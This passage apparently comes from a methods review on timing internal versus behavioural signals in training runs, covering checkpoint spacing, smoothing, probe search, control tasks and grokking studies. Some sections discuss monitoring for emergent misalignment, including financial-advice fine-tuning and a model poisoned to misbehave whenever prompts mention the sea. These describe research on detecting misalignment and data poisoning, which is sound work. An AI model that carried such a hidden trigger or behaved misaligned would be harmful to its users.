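Internal signals are often cheaper to measure than behaviour, so researchers may log them more often. Rounding up to the next checkpoint delays an onset by half the spacing on average. If a researcher logs the internal signal every 100 steps and behaviour every 1,000, the average delays are about 50 and 500 steps, and the average false lead is

(1,000 − 100)/2 = 450 steps.

In the imaginary run, where the true lead is zero, a threshold of 0.5 for both signals puts both onsets at step 5,000, which is a checkpoint for each. Raising the threshold to 0.51 moves the true crossing to step 5,010. The internal onset is then recorded at step 5,100 and the behavioural onset at step 6,000, so raising the threshold by 0.01 produces a recorded lead of 900 steps.

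Repeating the experiment makes the false lead look more convincing. With a true lead of zero, the internal signal would come first in nine runs out of ten and tie in the rest, so a statistical test of the order would support a lead that does not exist. This can be fixed by discarding the internal readings that fall between behavioural checks before calculating either onset.

### Consecutive evaluations and moving averages

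Requiring a signal to stay above its threshold for K evaluations in a row, spaced D steps apart, delays the alarm by another (K − 1)D steps. Including the average wait of D/2 steps between the crossing and the next evaluation, the average delay is (K − ½)D. For three evaluations 1,000 steps apart, this is 2,500 steps. An internal signal that needs only one reading above its threshold and is logged every 100 steps has an average delay of 50 steps, so it gains a false lead of 2,450 steps on average.

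Noise makes the wait longer. If each evaluation after the change lands above the threshold with probability p, the average number of evaluations needed to get three in a row above it is (1 − p³)/(p³(1 − p)). This is 3.7 when p is 0.9 and 14 when p is 0.5.

Researchers sometimes avoid the delay by dating the onset to the first evaluation in the successful series. Lin and Wang use a rule of this kind to select runs, taking the first evaluation at which accuracy reaches a set level and stays there for the next three evaluations. The rule is reasonable for dating the event that an alarm is meant to predict, because nobody needs to know that date immediately, but it is not valid for dating the alarm itself. If evaluations are 100 steps apart, an alarm dated to step 4,000 by this rule could not have sounded until step 4,300.

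A trailing average, which uses only the current and earlier readings, also causes delay. An average of the last w readings lags a steadily rising signal by (w − 1)D/2 steps. Golwala smoothed gradients with an exponential average that keeps 99% of its previous value at each step, which gives an effective window of 100 steps. This average lags a steady rise by 99 steps and takes 69 steps to reflect half of a sudden jump.

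A centred average uses readings from before and after each step, so it can make a change appear before it happens. The table shows how each kind of smoothing affects the imaginary run at a threshold of 0.1.

| Smoothing | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|
| None | 4,451 |
| Trailing average over 1,000 steps | 4,830 |
| Centred average over 1,000 steps | 4,330 |

The centred value at step 4,330 includes readings up to step 4,830, so it cannot be calculated any earlier than the trailing one. Using centred smoothing for the internal signal and trailing smoothing for behaviour therefore adds a false lead of 500 steps. The distortion is worse for abrupt changes. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1, its centred average over 1,000 steps rises above 0.1 about 400 steps before the jump.

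Brain researchers have disagreed about how much filtering distorts onset times. VanRullen found that it shifted the apparent onset of a simulated brain response by tens or even hundreds of milliseconds, and concluded that studies of onsets should not use filters at all. Widmann and Schröger (2012), in *Filter Effects and Filter Artifacts in the Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*, replied that better filters reduced the error to about 4–12 milliseconds, and that realistic recordings are often too noisy to use unfiltered. Filters that use only past data don't make onsets appear too early, but they add a delay. For training signals, the simplest fair choice is to smooth both the internal and the behavioural signal with the same trailing average and include the resulting delay in the alarm time.

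Smoothing can also exaggerate a lag. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) checked small transformers every 250 steps and tracked effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses. Its steepest fall, located with a five-step moving average, came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. If the average covers each checkpoint and the four before it, smoothing accounts for about 500 of those steps. The fall would still come about 400 steps after grokking, which is consistent with their conclusion that it does not cause grokking.

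### A search for an internal sign of misalignment

Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad and good financial advice in alternating phases. Their experiment combines unequal logging with a forward-looking measure. Training left the model's original weights fixed and changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

They saved the adapter every 5 steps and tested behaviour at "every 25th checkpoint". That means every 125 steps if they were counting saved checkpoints, or every 25 if they were counting training steps. Each phase lasted about 700 steps, so it had about five behavioural tests in the first case or 28 in the second. This difference in spacing alone would give the internal signal an average false lead of 60 steps in the first case or 10 in the second. They also describe the model as realigned by step 5 of a phase, so some tests must have been closer together.

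The internal signal measured how sharply the adapter's path turned. At each step t, Rao and colleagues compared the direction from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier with the direction from the current weights to the weights five steps later. A score of −1 means the path is straight, and +1 means it has completely reversed. The score for step 200 is not available until step 205, a small delay compared with the gaps between behavioural tests.

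Earlier work by Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn at the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 of the first bad phase, but it did not match the misalignment scores and did not recur in later phases. In those phases, the path turned back and forth repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size was no more helpful. Rao and colleagues concluded that no internal transition consistently predicted misalignment.

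Unequal logging favoured the internal signal, so it cannot explain this failure. But the behavioural tests were up to 125 steps apart, which makes it hard to match a particular spike to a particular rise in misalignment. The graphs that Rao and colleagues compare are also labelled as coming from different set-ups, with the turning measured in a minimal adapter and the misalignment in a much larger one. The result is evidence, from one model, against using these two measures as alarms. It is only weak evidence about monitors that use activations, such as the one Nghiem and colleagues built.

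The behavioural results also changed when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model and protect it from a second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, bad advice could misalign the model again.

### What public checkpoints can show

Few researchers can train a large language model themselves, so many studies use the checkpoints that developers publish, which are often far apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart.

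Howe used public checkpoints to test whether attention to the previous token, the precursor of induction, also comes first in models trained by others. The behavioural signal was again the advantage on repeated random sequences. After studying five series of Pythia models, Howe fixed the thresholds at 0.10 for the precursor and 2 nats for the behaviour, then applied them to the OLMo and OLMo-2 families.

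| Family | Last checkpoint without induction (tokens) | Precursor score there | Behavioural advantage there (nats) | First checkpoint with induction (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

In each family, at least one checkpoint has the precursor without the behaviour. A coarse grid can therefore establish the order if a checkpoint happens to fall between the two onsets. The evidence is strongest for OLMo-2, where the advantage was slightly negative at 1 billion tokens, so any positive behavioural threshold would give the same order. In OLMo, the behaviour was already rising at 8 billion tokens, and a threshold of 0.5 nats would have counted it as present. Pythia's onset does not depend on the behavioural threshold only because no checkpoint falls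 on the steep part of the curve.

The checkpoints are too far apart to show much about the size of the lead. In OLMo-2, the precursor crossed its threshold by 1 billion tokens, and the behaviour crossed between 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. The true lead could be a few million tokens or nearly 21 billion. A midpoint estimate would be hard to defend because Pythia acquired induction by 2.1 billion tokens.

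A denser series of checkpoints could narrow this down. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 37 early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, saved every 1,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens. Even this spacing is too coarse for the fastest changes. A probe for morally loaded words passed its threshold at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start, so the onset could be anywhere in the first 1,000 steps.

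Public checkpoints also cannot show whether the precursor predicts which of several similar runs will acquire induction first. All five Pythia series acquired it at the same checkpoint, and each configuration has only one run.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, gives a lead as a ratio. The study follows attention heads, the components that look up earlier tokens, at ten checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. In the head that became best at induction, the output began to vary in many more directions by 0.54 billion tokens. The head's attention pattern passed the threshold for induction by 6.3 billion, so Xu reports a lead of about 12 times. (Both signals are internal, so this is not a lead over behaviour.)

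Based on the neighbouring checkpoints, the first change happened between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens and the second between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 47. Another measurement in the same paper suggests that the ratio is near the lower end. At step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, at least one head was already well past the induction threshold. If it was the same head, adding this checkpoint would cut the reported ratio from 12 to 4.

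Wide gaps can also make a gradual change look sudden. Xu describes a sharp transition in OLMo, where the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints. Those checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's training run. A steady increase over that period would have produced the same two numbers.

### Steps, tokens and fractions

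Steps and tokens differ only by a fixed factor within a run with a constant batch size, but the choice between them matters when comparing runs. Step 10,000 is 21 billion tokens into training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model but 42 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the larger model's batches contain twice as many tokens.

Howe's experiments show why no single unit of training time works for every comparison. Halving the batch size more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and induction, but each step used half as many tokens, so the gap was only 1.18 times as long in tokens. Counting tokens therefore removes most of the effect of batch size, but it does not reduce the similar effect of halving the learning rate.

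The ratio of the alarm step to the event step is the same in steps and in tokens, so using it avoids having to choose between them. Howe's median ratio was 0.84, a lead of about 16% of the time to induction. Half of the 80 runs had ratios between 0.825 and 0.865, although their times to induction differed by up to a factor of three.

Other signals do not follow this pattern. In the SCAN runs where Xu measured curvature, the lead was 53% of the time to grokking at the highest learning rate and 97% at the lowest.

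A constant fraction is useful for forecasting, but it is not evidence of a true lead. In the imaginary run, both signals are the same curve, yet thresholds of 0.1 and 0.98 put the first onset at 75% of the time to the second. Slowing the whole run down would not change that figure.

"Fraction of training" can also mean the fraction of the full run, which depends on when the developer stopped. In Xu's study of attention heads, Pythia had two thirds of its final induction heads by 6 billion tokens, OLMo by 10 billion and OLMoE, a related model, by 41 billion. These are 2.0%, 0.3% and 0.8% of their full runs. Pythia reached this point in the fewest tokens but the largest fraction of its run, mainly because its training was much shorter.

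A logarithmic axis shows ratios as distances, so the gap between steps 100 and 200 looks as wide as the gap between steps 10,000 and 20,000, although the second gives a developer 100 times as many steps in which to act. The formula for interval censoring also uses ratios when checkpoints are spaced geometrically. If each checkpoint's step number is r times the previous one's, an observed lead of k checkpoints means that the true ratio between the steps at which the two signals appear is between r^(k−1) and r^(k+1).

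A developer who wants to know how much time they have to react needs the lead time in steps or hours, while a researcher comparing fast and slow runs may prefer a ratio. Readers can calculate either if a paper reports both onsets for every run, with their intervals and the batch size.

### Denser logging around a suspected change

Checking every step takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to check rarely at first and more often once something seems to be happening. It is risky to base that switch on the internal signal alone.

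Suppose a researcher logs the internal signal every 100 steps and tests behaviour every 1,000, but switches to testing behaviour every 100 steps as soon as the internal alarm fires. In one run, behaviour changes at step 4,250 and the internal signal at step 4,550. The alarm fires at step 4,600 and triggers a behavioural test, which finds the change, so both onsets are recorded at step 4,600. In a second run, the internal signal changes at step 4,550 and behaviour at step 4,850. The alarm fires at step 4,600 as before, and the behavioural onset is recorded at step 4,900. The true leads are −300 and +300 steps, which average zero. The recorded leads are 0 and +300, which average +150, because behaviour was tested too rarely before the alarm to date the first run's change accurately.

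Saving the weights often and measuring them later avoids this. The researcher can then measure both signals at the same steps, including steps before the alarm. A binary search for each onset reduces the number of measurements. It tests the middle of the interval, keeps the half that contains the crossing and repeats. Seven extra tests narrow a 1,000-step interval to fewer than 10 steps. This works only if the signal crosses its threshold once. In Xu's unstable Dyck runs, the search could land on any of the many crossings.

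If researchers build an internal measure from a set of checkpoints, their choice of checkpoints can also change what the measure detects. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) extracted features from many checkpoints of a Pythia model at once and found that 24.1% of the features peaked early and then faded. When it extracted features from the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%. The original features still showed the early pattern when viewed only from step 256, but finding them had required the earlier checkpoints. A schedule that starts too late can therefore miss an early internal change altogether.

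## Searching many probes for the earliest one

A researcher looking for an early internal signal usually tries more than one. A network has many layers and features, and the onset measured for each varies with the threshold, smoothing window and random seed. Reporting only the earliest onset overstates the lead, even if none of the signals leads.

A search over 12 layers, 20 features per layer, 4 thresholds, 3 smoothing windows and 5 seeds for training the probe produces 14,400 possible onsets, whereas the behavioural signal often has one measure and one threshold. The search for misalignment features mentioned earlier started from 2.1 million features.

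Keeping the earliest onset across several thresholds selects the lowest threshold, which lengthens the lead in every run. Keeping the earliest onset across features or seeds lengthens the lead by chance, and the size of that effect is easy to estimate.

### The earliest of many equal signals

Suppose that in the imaginary run, behaviour and 100 internal signals all change at step 5,000. Noise shifts each recorded onset by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 200 steps. A signal chosen in advance then has an average lead of zero, but the earliest of m signals appears ahead of the true change by σ × E(m) on average, where E(m) is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution.

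*VST* (2026), a paper on automated searches for trading strategies, uses the same quantity to estimate how good the best of many worthless strategies would look. It gives the approximation

E(m) ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(em)),

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability q. For m = 100, this is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5, so the best of 100 signals appears about 500 steps early.

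| Signals tried | Average false lead, independent errors (steps) | Average false lead, errors with correlation 0.75 (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | 150 |
| 100 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 770 | 390 |

Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so their probes tend to be early or late together. This correlation reduces the false lead. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the signals share part of their error, and the shared part cannot make one signal appear earlier than another. The rest of the error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), which is half of σ when ρ is 0.75.

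The false lead grows slowly with the number of signals but in direct proportion to the noise, so searching for the earliest signal tends to select unreliable ones. If 50 signals have a σ of 100 steps and another 50 have a σ of 400, the earliest signal almost always comes from the noisier group and appears about 900 steps early.

Repeating the training run helps only if the researcher keeps the same signal throughout. Averaging each signal's onset over ten runs cuts σ from 200 to 63 steps, so the earliest of 100 signals appears only about 160 steps early. If the researcher instead picks the earliest signal separately in each run, the false lead stays at 500 steps regardless of the number of runs.

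A perfect record is also weaker evidence after a search. Ignoring ties, a signal with no true lead comes before behaviour in about half of all runs, so it has a 1 in 512 chance of doing so in all of nine runs. Among 1,000 such signals, about two would have a perfect record by luck.

### Choosing on some runs and testing on others

The simplest remedy is to choose the probe and alarm rule on one set of training runs, freeze them, and measure the lead on new runs. A probe that was selected by chance and has no true lead will average a lead of zero there. Howe's label-free measure of grokking failed this test.

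Using separate runs to choose the probe leaves fewer for measuring the lead. If the two onsets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 200 steps each, the lead in a single run has a standard deviation of 283 steps. The mean lead over 20 runs has a standard error of 63 steps. If ten of those runs are used to choose the probe, the mean over the other ten has a standard error of 89 steps, which is small enough to establish a lead of 500 steps but not one of 100.

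Holding back some checkpoints from the same run does not have the same effect. A network has nearly the same weights at step 4,100 as at step 4,000, so a chance rise at one checkpoint will probably be present at the other. A thousand checkpoints can date a run's two onsets very precisely, but they give only one lead time and cannot show whether it would recur in another run.

Brain-imaging researchers have the same difficulty with successive measurements from one person. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, explain that a test based on shuffling data is valid only if shuffling would make no difference when there is no effect. Successive measurements usually break this rule because they are correlated, so researchers have to keep each person's data together as a block. In a lead-time study, they have to do the same with the data from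 each training run.

### Correcting for the number of probes

If there are too few runs to divide, a researcher can test every probe on all the runs and require stronger evidence. The stricter standard is necessary because 15 independent tests of useless probes, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

One option is a maximum-statistic permutation test. It assumes that errors are symmetric, so if no probe has a true lead, a lead of +300 steps is as likely as one of −300. The researcher picks some of the runs at random, reverses the sign of every probe's lead in those runs, and records the largest average lead among the probes. Repeating this many times shows how large that maximum tends to be by chance. A probe's observed average lead is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

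Reversing all the probes in a run together preserves the correlations between them, so searching many similar probes isn't penalised more than necessary. If some probes are noisier than others, the researcher should first divide each average lead by its standard error so that the noisiest probes don't determine the threshold for the rest.

The test needs a minimum number of runs. Winkler and colleagues note that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of arrangements. Four runs have only 16 arrangements of signs, so the p-value cannot fall below 6%, while five runs allow a p-value of 3%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of probes. With 1,000 probes, each would need a p-value below 0.00005, which requires at least 15 runs.

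False discovery control is more lenient because it allows some of the selected probes to be wrong and limits their average share. In the standard procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and selects the first k probes. This is sensible for choosing probes to test on new runs, but poor for finding the earliest signal, because a single false discovery can set the earliest onset.

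Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, measured this weakness in simulated brain recordings. The simulated response began at 160 milliseconds. Rousselet tested for it every 2 milliseconds and took the first significant result as the onset.

| Method | Median error | Share of onsets placed too early |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms late | 1.5% |
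| Standard false discovery control | 22 ms late | 32.3% |
| Stricter false discovery control | 40 ms late | 5.4% |
| Change-point detection | 24 ms late | 5.6% |

Standard false discovery control has the smallest median error but places almost a third of the onsets before the response began. Change-point detection, which fits abrupt changes to the whole curve instead of testing each moment separately, performs best overall. But Rousselet's version assumes that a change took place, so it could still return an onset in a negative run.

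### How a strict correction hides a true lead

In Rousselet's simulation, the maximum-statistic method rarely detects an onset too early, but it typically detects it 44 milliseconds late. If a researcher corrects the internal onset this way but not the behavioural onset, the method's delay shortens the measured lead.

In the imaginary run, the sample-size formula gives step 4,476 as the detection point for an internal signal with a full effect of three standard deviations, measured on 100 prompts, when the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above the baseline. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 probes raises the threshold to 3.89 standard errors and delays detection by 152 steps, to step 4,628. If behaviour truly trailed the internal signal by 150 steps, correcting only the internal signal's threshold would erase the whole lead.

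Testing a frozen probe on new runs avoids this problem, because those runs need no correction for the earlier search. If there are no new runs, the researcher can date both onsets with ordinary thresholds and apply the maximum-statistic test to the leads between them. The correction then requires stronger evidence for a lead without making either onset date later.

These methods correct only for leads that arise by chance. If every run uses an internal threshold of 0.1 and a behavioural threshold of 0.98, the false lead of about 1,520 steps appears in every run, so it will be highly significant in a permutation test and will recur in new runs.

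### Untrained networks as a control

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that appeared to respond to the photographs.

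The paper reproduces the effect in a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. A search through the main directions of variation in every layer finds several directions that correlate with whether a film review is positive. Each correlation is weak, so a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them.

Such a correction does not remove all false findings. The paper also trains probes for the same property on the real BERT and on 100 copies with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model do much better than guessing, but on no layer is their advantage over the random copies statistically significant. The reviews' wording contains a lot of information about their sentiment, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

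A probe like this could already be above its threshold at step 0. The researcher would then record the longest possible lead for a property that training did not create. Running the same probe on untrained networks for comparison prevents this. If the probe scores higher on the real network than on all B untrained ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 untrained networks are enough to get below 5%.

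The conclusions we can draw from comparing a trained network with a random one depend on which parts are randomised. To test for knowledge of geography in a Pythia model, the paper keeps the trained word representations and randomises only the layers above them. The word representations alone account for about 45% of the variation in the locations of place names. The last layers do significantly better than their randomised counterparts, so training added something there. If the paper had also randomised the word representations, it would have credited the layers with information that was already in their input.

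### Control tasks

An untrained network is the right comparison for step 0, but a probe can also exploit changes later in training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for probes that memorise. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

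A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the flexible probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers, as the results for the linear probe show.

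| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that the layer 2 probe relies less on recognising individual words, so its accuracy must come from something the network learned.

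A researcher could run the control task at every checkpoint and record when selectivity rises instead of when accuracy rises. But selectivity can also rise because control accuracy falls, and lower control accuracy is the only reason layer 2's selectivity is higher than layer 1's. If a network gradually made individual words harder to identify, selectivity would rise even if the probe became no better at the real task. The researcher should therefore plot real-task accuracy and control accuracy as separate curves.

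Control tasks have other limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language because it gives a word such as "love" only one label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the activations contain nothing useful for the control task.

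A control is more informative if it targets the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

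In a training run, the equivalent shortcut is the training step. Many things change steadily during training, so a probe trained to separate checkpoints before grokking from those after it could learn only to recognise late checkpoints. The matching control shuffles the labels among runs at the same step, which keeps the step as informative as before but removes any other link with grokking. The control requires runs that grok at different times.

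### Sivasankar's withdrawn claims

Sivasankar's work on synchronisation in small transformers shows how several of these problems can affect one paper, and how much of the result remains after the author deals with them. The internal measure uses each unit's activation profile, which is its average activation for each correct answer. Sivasankar lists the answers in a chosen order, finds the strongest frequency in each unit's profile, and calculates the largest share of units with the same strongest frequency. This share is then rescaled so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

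The first version of the paper, *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, reported that this measure led grokking in all nine runs on modular addition, by 1,722 steps on average. Sivasankar also reported a permutation test in support of the measure. The current version replaces this test and withdraws the two claims about causation and earliest prediction.

The causal claim came from an experiment that restarted training with different amounts of weight decay at step 1,000, when the measure was already high. The network grokked 3,000 steps later with normal weight decay, 1,500 with double and 1,000 with triple. This is good evidence that weight decay affects the timing of grokking. But as Sivasankar now acknowledges, the experiment never altered synchronisation, so it could not show that synchronisation causes anything.

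The claim to be the earliest predictor failed because memorisation comes first, and because the measure predicts the time of grokking poorly.

The permutation test had a more basic fault. According to the first version, it shuffled the preferred frequencies among the units. If 300 of 512 units prefer frequency 5, then 300 still prefer it after any shuffle, so the measure cannot change. The shuffled values had a standard deviation of at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The test therefore could not show how much agreement to expect by chance.

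Sivasankar used 200 untrained networks as the baseline for each task and reading. For networks that compose permutations of five objects, 95% of the untrained networks scored below 0.40, whereas 95% of random-noise scores fell below 0.08. An alarm calibrated on noise would have been useless because the average untrained network scored 0.20 and would have triggered it at step 0. The actual threshold of 0.50 was high enough to avoid this. Only 3 of 1,200 untrained networks exceeded it in the experiments on groups, and none did for multiplication with the answers in the suitable order.

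For multiplication, the first version also mistakenly grouped the profile's inputs by their sum rather than by the answer to the problem. Based on this profile, it reported that synchronisation came 10,000 steps after grokking and concluded that the early signal was specific to addition.

### One activation profile read three ways

The corrected experiment used 60 networks that learned multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113, with 20 for each modulus. Sivasankar computed one activation profile at each checkpoint and read it with the answers in three orders: successive powers of a single number, ordinary numerical order, and random order (averaged over 20 shuffles). The measure reached 0.50 first with the powers order, which suits multiplication, in all 60 networks, or in 59 if it had to stay there for 500 steps.

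The network and the activations are identical, so nothing inside the network can explain the difference in timing. A shared threshold of 0.50 is easier to reach with the suitable order. For multiplication modulo 97, the 95% level in untrained networks is 0.24 with the suitable order and 0.05 with numerical order, so the measure has to rise by 0.26 and 0.45 respectively.

Equal-rise thresholds remove this advantage. Each reading's threshold is its 95% level in untrained networks plus a fixed rise that is the same for every reading. The table compares the suitable order with numerical order and leaves out ties.

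| Modulus | Rise of 0.10, single crossing | Rise of 0.10, held for 500 steps | Rise of 0.35, held for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Earlier in 16, later in 4 | Earlier in 20, later in 0 | Earlier in 16, later in 3 |
| 97 | Earlier in 19, later in 0 | Earlier in 20, later in 0 | Earlier in 18, later in 1 |
| 113 | Earlier in 16, later in 2 | Earlier in 17, later in 1 | Earlier in 20, later in 0 |

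The small rises give the fairest comparison. Sivasankar calculates that a layer perfectly organised around one frequency would score only about 0.35 to 0.40 in an unsuitable order, so a rise of 0.35 requires nearly the highest score possible in that order. Even with a rise of 0.10, the suitable order clearly comes first.

The result does not extend to every task. For permutations of five objects, with a rise of 0.10 and a single crossing, the reading that suits the task came earlier than the order in the data set in only 11 runs and later in 9. With a rise of 0.35, it came earlier in 19 runs and later in 1. For the rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon, with a single crossing, the suitable reading came earlier in 4 to 6 runs and later in 11 to 13, depending on the rise. None of these polygon differences is large enough to rule out chance.

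Unequal thresholds had also misled Sivasankar in unpublished drafts, which compared the main measure at a threshold of 0.50 with a simpler control at 0.80. On one task, the control with answers in random order reached its threshold before grokking in only 1 of 20 runs, and Sivasankar concluded that a random order destroys the signal. With the threshold lowered to 0.50, the same control reached it before grokking in 19 of 20 runs.

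Sivasankar separates planned analyses from exploratory ones but does not correct for multiple comparisons. This hardly matters for a result of 60 out of 60, but it does for weaker findings. For example, one correlation of 0.53 has a p-value of 0.02, which rises to 0.18 after a Bonferroni correction for nine tasks.

### An internal measure that changes after grokking

The choice of internal measure can even reverse the order of events. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a separate paper from the entropy study described earlier, followed the effective rank of a network's embedding, the table of numbers that represents each input symbol. If p_k is the share of the table's total variation along direction k, the effective rank is

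exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k),

which is 1 when there is only one direction and equals the number of directions when all contribute equally. In small networks learning addition and multiplication modulo 59, the effective rank kept falling long after test accuracy reached 90%. It settled near its final level at least 10,000 steps after grokking, with a median lag of 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication.

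Part of this lag comes from the onset criterion. Truong defines the time of compression as the first step after grokking at which the rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. The lag therefore cannot be negative, and the criterion marks the end of the change rather than its beginning. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% increases the typical lag from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time to grokking.

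In another experiment in the same paper, Truong compared a simple network without attention, a transformer, and the same transformer with LayerNorm, a common step that rescales activations. By the time of grokking, the rank had completed 66% of its total fall in the simple network, 87% in the plain transformer and 25% in the transformer with LayerNorm. Dating compression to the halfway point of the total fall would therefore put it before grokking in the first two and after it in the third. These percentages come from few seeds, but the effect of LayerNorm is large.

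The paper also describes a pattern that disappeared with more data. With only four or five settings, weight size appeared to predict when compression would finish in the addition task (rank correlation 0.95). With nine settings, the correlation fell to 0.29, and Truong withdrew the interpretation.

To show that different measures can change on opposite sides of grokking, Truong cites a lead of about 1,700 steps from the first version of Sivasankar's paper. That number no longer has support, because the current version omits all the modular addition results. Sivasankar writes that they have not been re-examined and that the paper does not rely on them. A reader had pointed out inconsistencies in the results, which are easy to find. For one run that grokked at step 4,000, the first version's tables put synchronisation at step 1,500 in one place and step 2,500 in another, while its text reports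 a value already above the threshold at step 1,000. The lead in that run could therefore be 1,500, 2,500 or 3,000 steps.

The 1,700-step lead may still be roughly right, since nobody has shown that it is wrong. The newer multiplication results can support Truong's broader point instead. In those results, the suitable order gave an average lead of 1,745 steps for modulus 97, which is close to 1,700 only by coincidence. But the two studies used different networks, and neither author measured both signals in the same run.

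## Choosing the behavioural measure without hindsight

Choosing the behavioural measure after seeing the results can also distort the comparison, and a single choice may be enough. A researcher who has already seen an internal signal rise can keep a coarse behavioural test that moves late, and report a lead. A critic of the same run can try finer tests until one moves early, and report that there was no lead.

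### The available measures

| Behavioural measure | What the researcher records | Main weakness as a comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail accuracy | Share of answers that are right | Stays flat until the right answer overtakes the wrong ones |
| Held-out loss | Average of −ln(probability of the right answer) on unseen examples | A few confident mistakes can hide progress elsewhere |
| Probability of the right answer | Its average over questions | Hardly moves while the probability is tiny, even if it grows a hundredfold |
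| Graded score | A judge's mark, for example from 0 to 100 | Depends on the judge and on any pass mark |
| Wider prompt set | Any of these on more kinds of question | More tests give more chances of a false alarm |
| Performance after light help | Score with a better prompt, or after brief further training of a copy | The help may teach the ability instead of revealing it |

Misaligned behaviour is harder to measure finely, because a prompt such as "hey I feel bored" has no single right answer whose probability a researcher could follow. One solution is to ask multiple-choice questions and measure the probability the model gives to the misaligned option, as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* does. Another is to ask the model about itself. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante,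 Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the realigned versions did.

A wider set of prompts helps only if it includes some that trigger the misbehaviour. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, describes a model trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

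Light help, such as rewording a request, can uncover an ability that ordinary questions miss. The image generator drew small blue circles only when researchers intervened on its internal representations, but a better-worded request might also have worked. Brief training is riskier, because it can change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. In an experiment by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 35 small training steps on secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score back down to 0.1%. A researcher who uses training as a test must therefore also give the same training to a checkpoint from before the change.

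### Four onsets from one run

The imaginary run shows how much the choice of measure matters. The internal signal equals the ability s(t) and fires when it reaches 0.1, at step 4,451. For every behavioural measure except the one in the first row of the table, s(t) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer when there is one wrong alternative. In the first row, an answer consists of ten symbols and s(t) is the chance of getting each one right, so the chance of getting all ten right is s(t)¹⁰.

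| Behavioural criterion | Behavioural onset (step) | Measured lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten symbols right 10% of the time | 5,338 | 887 |
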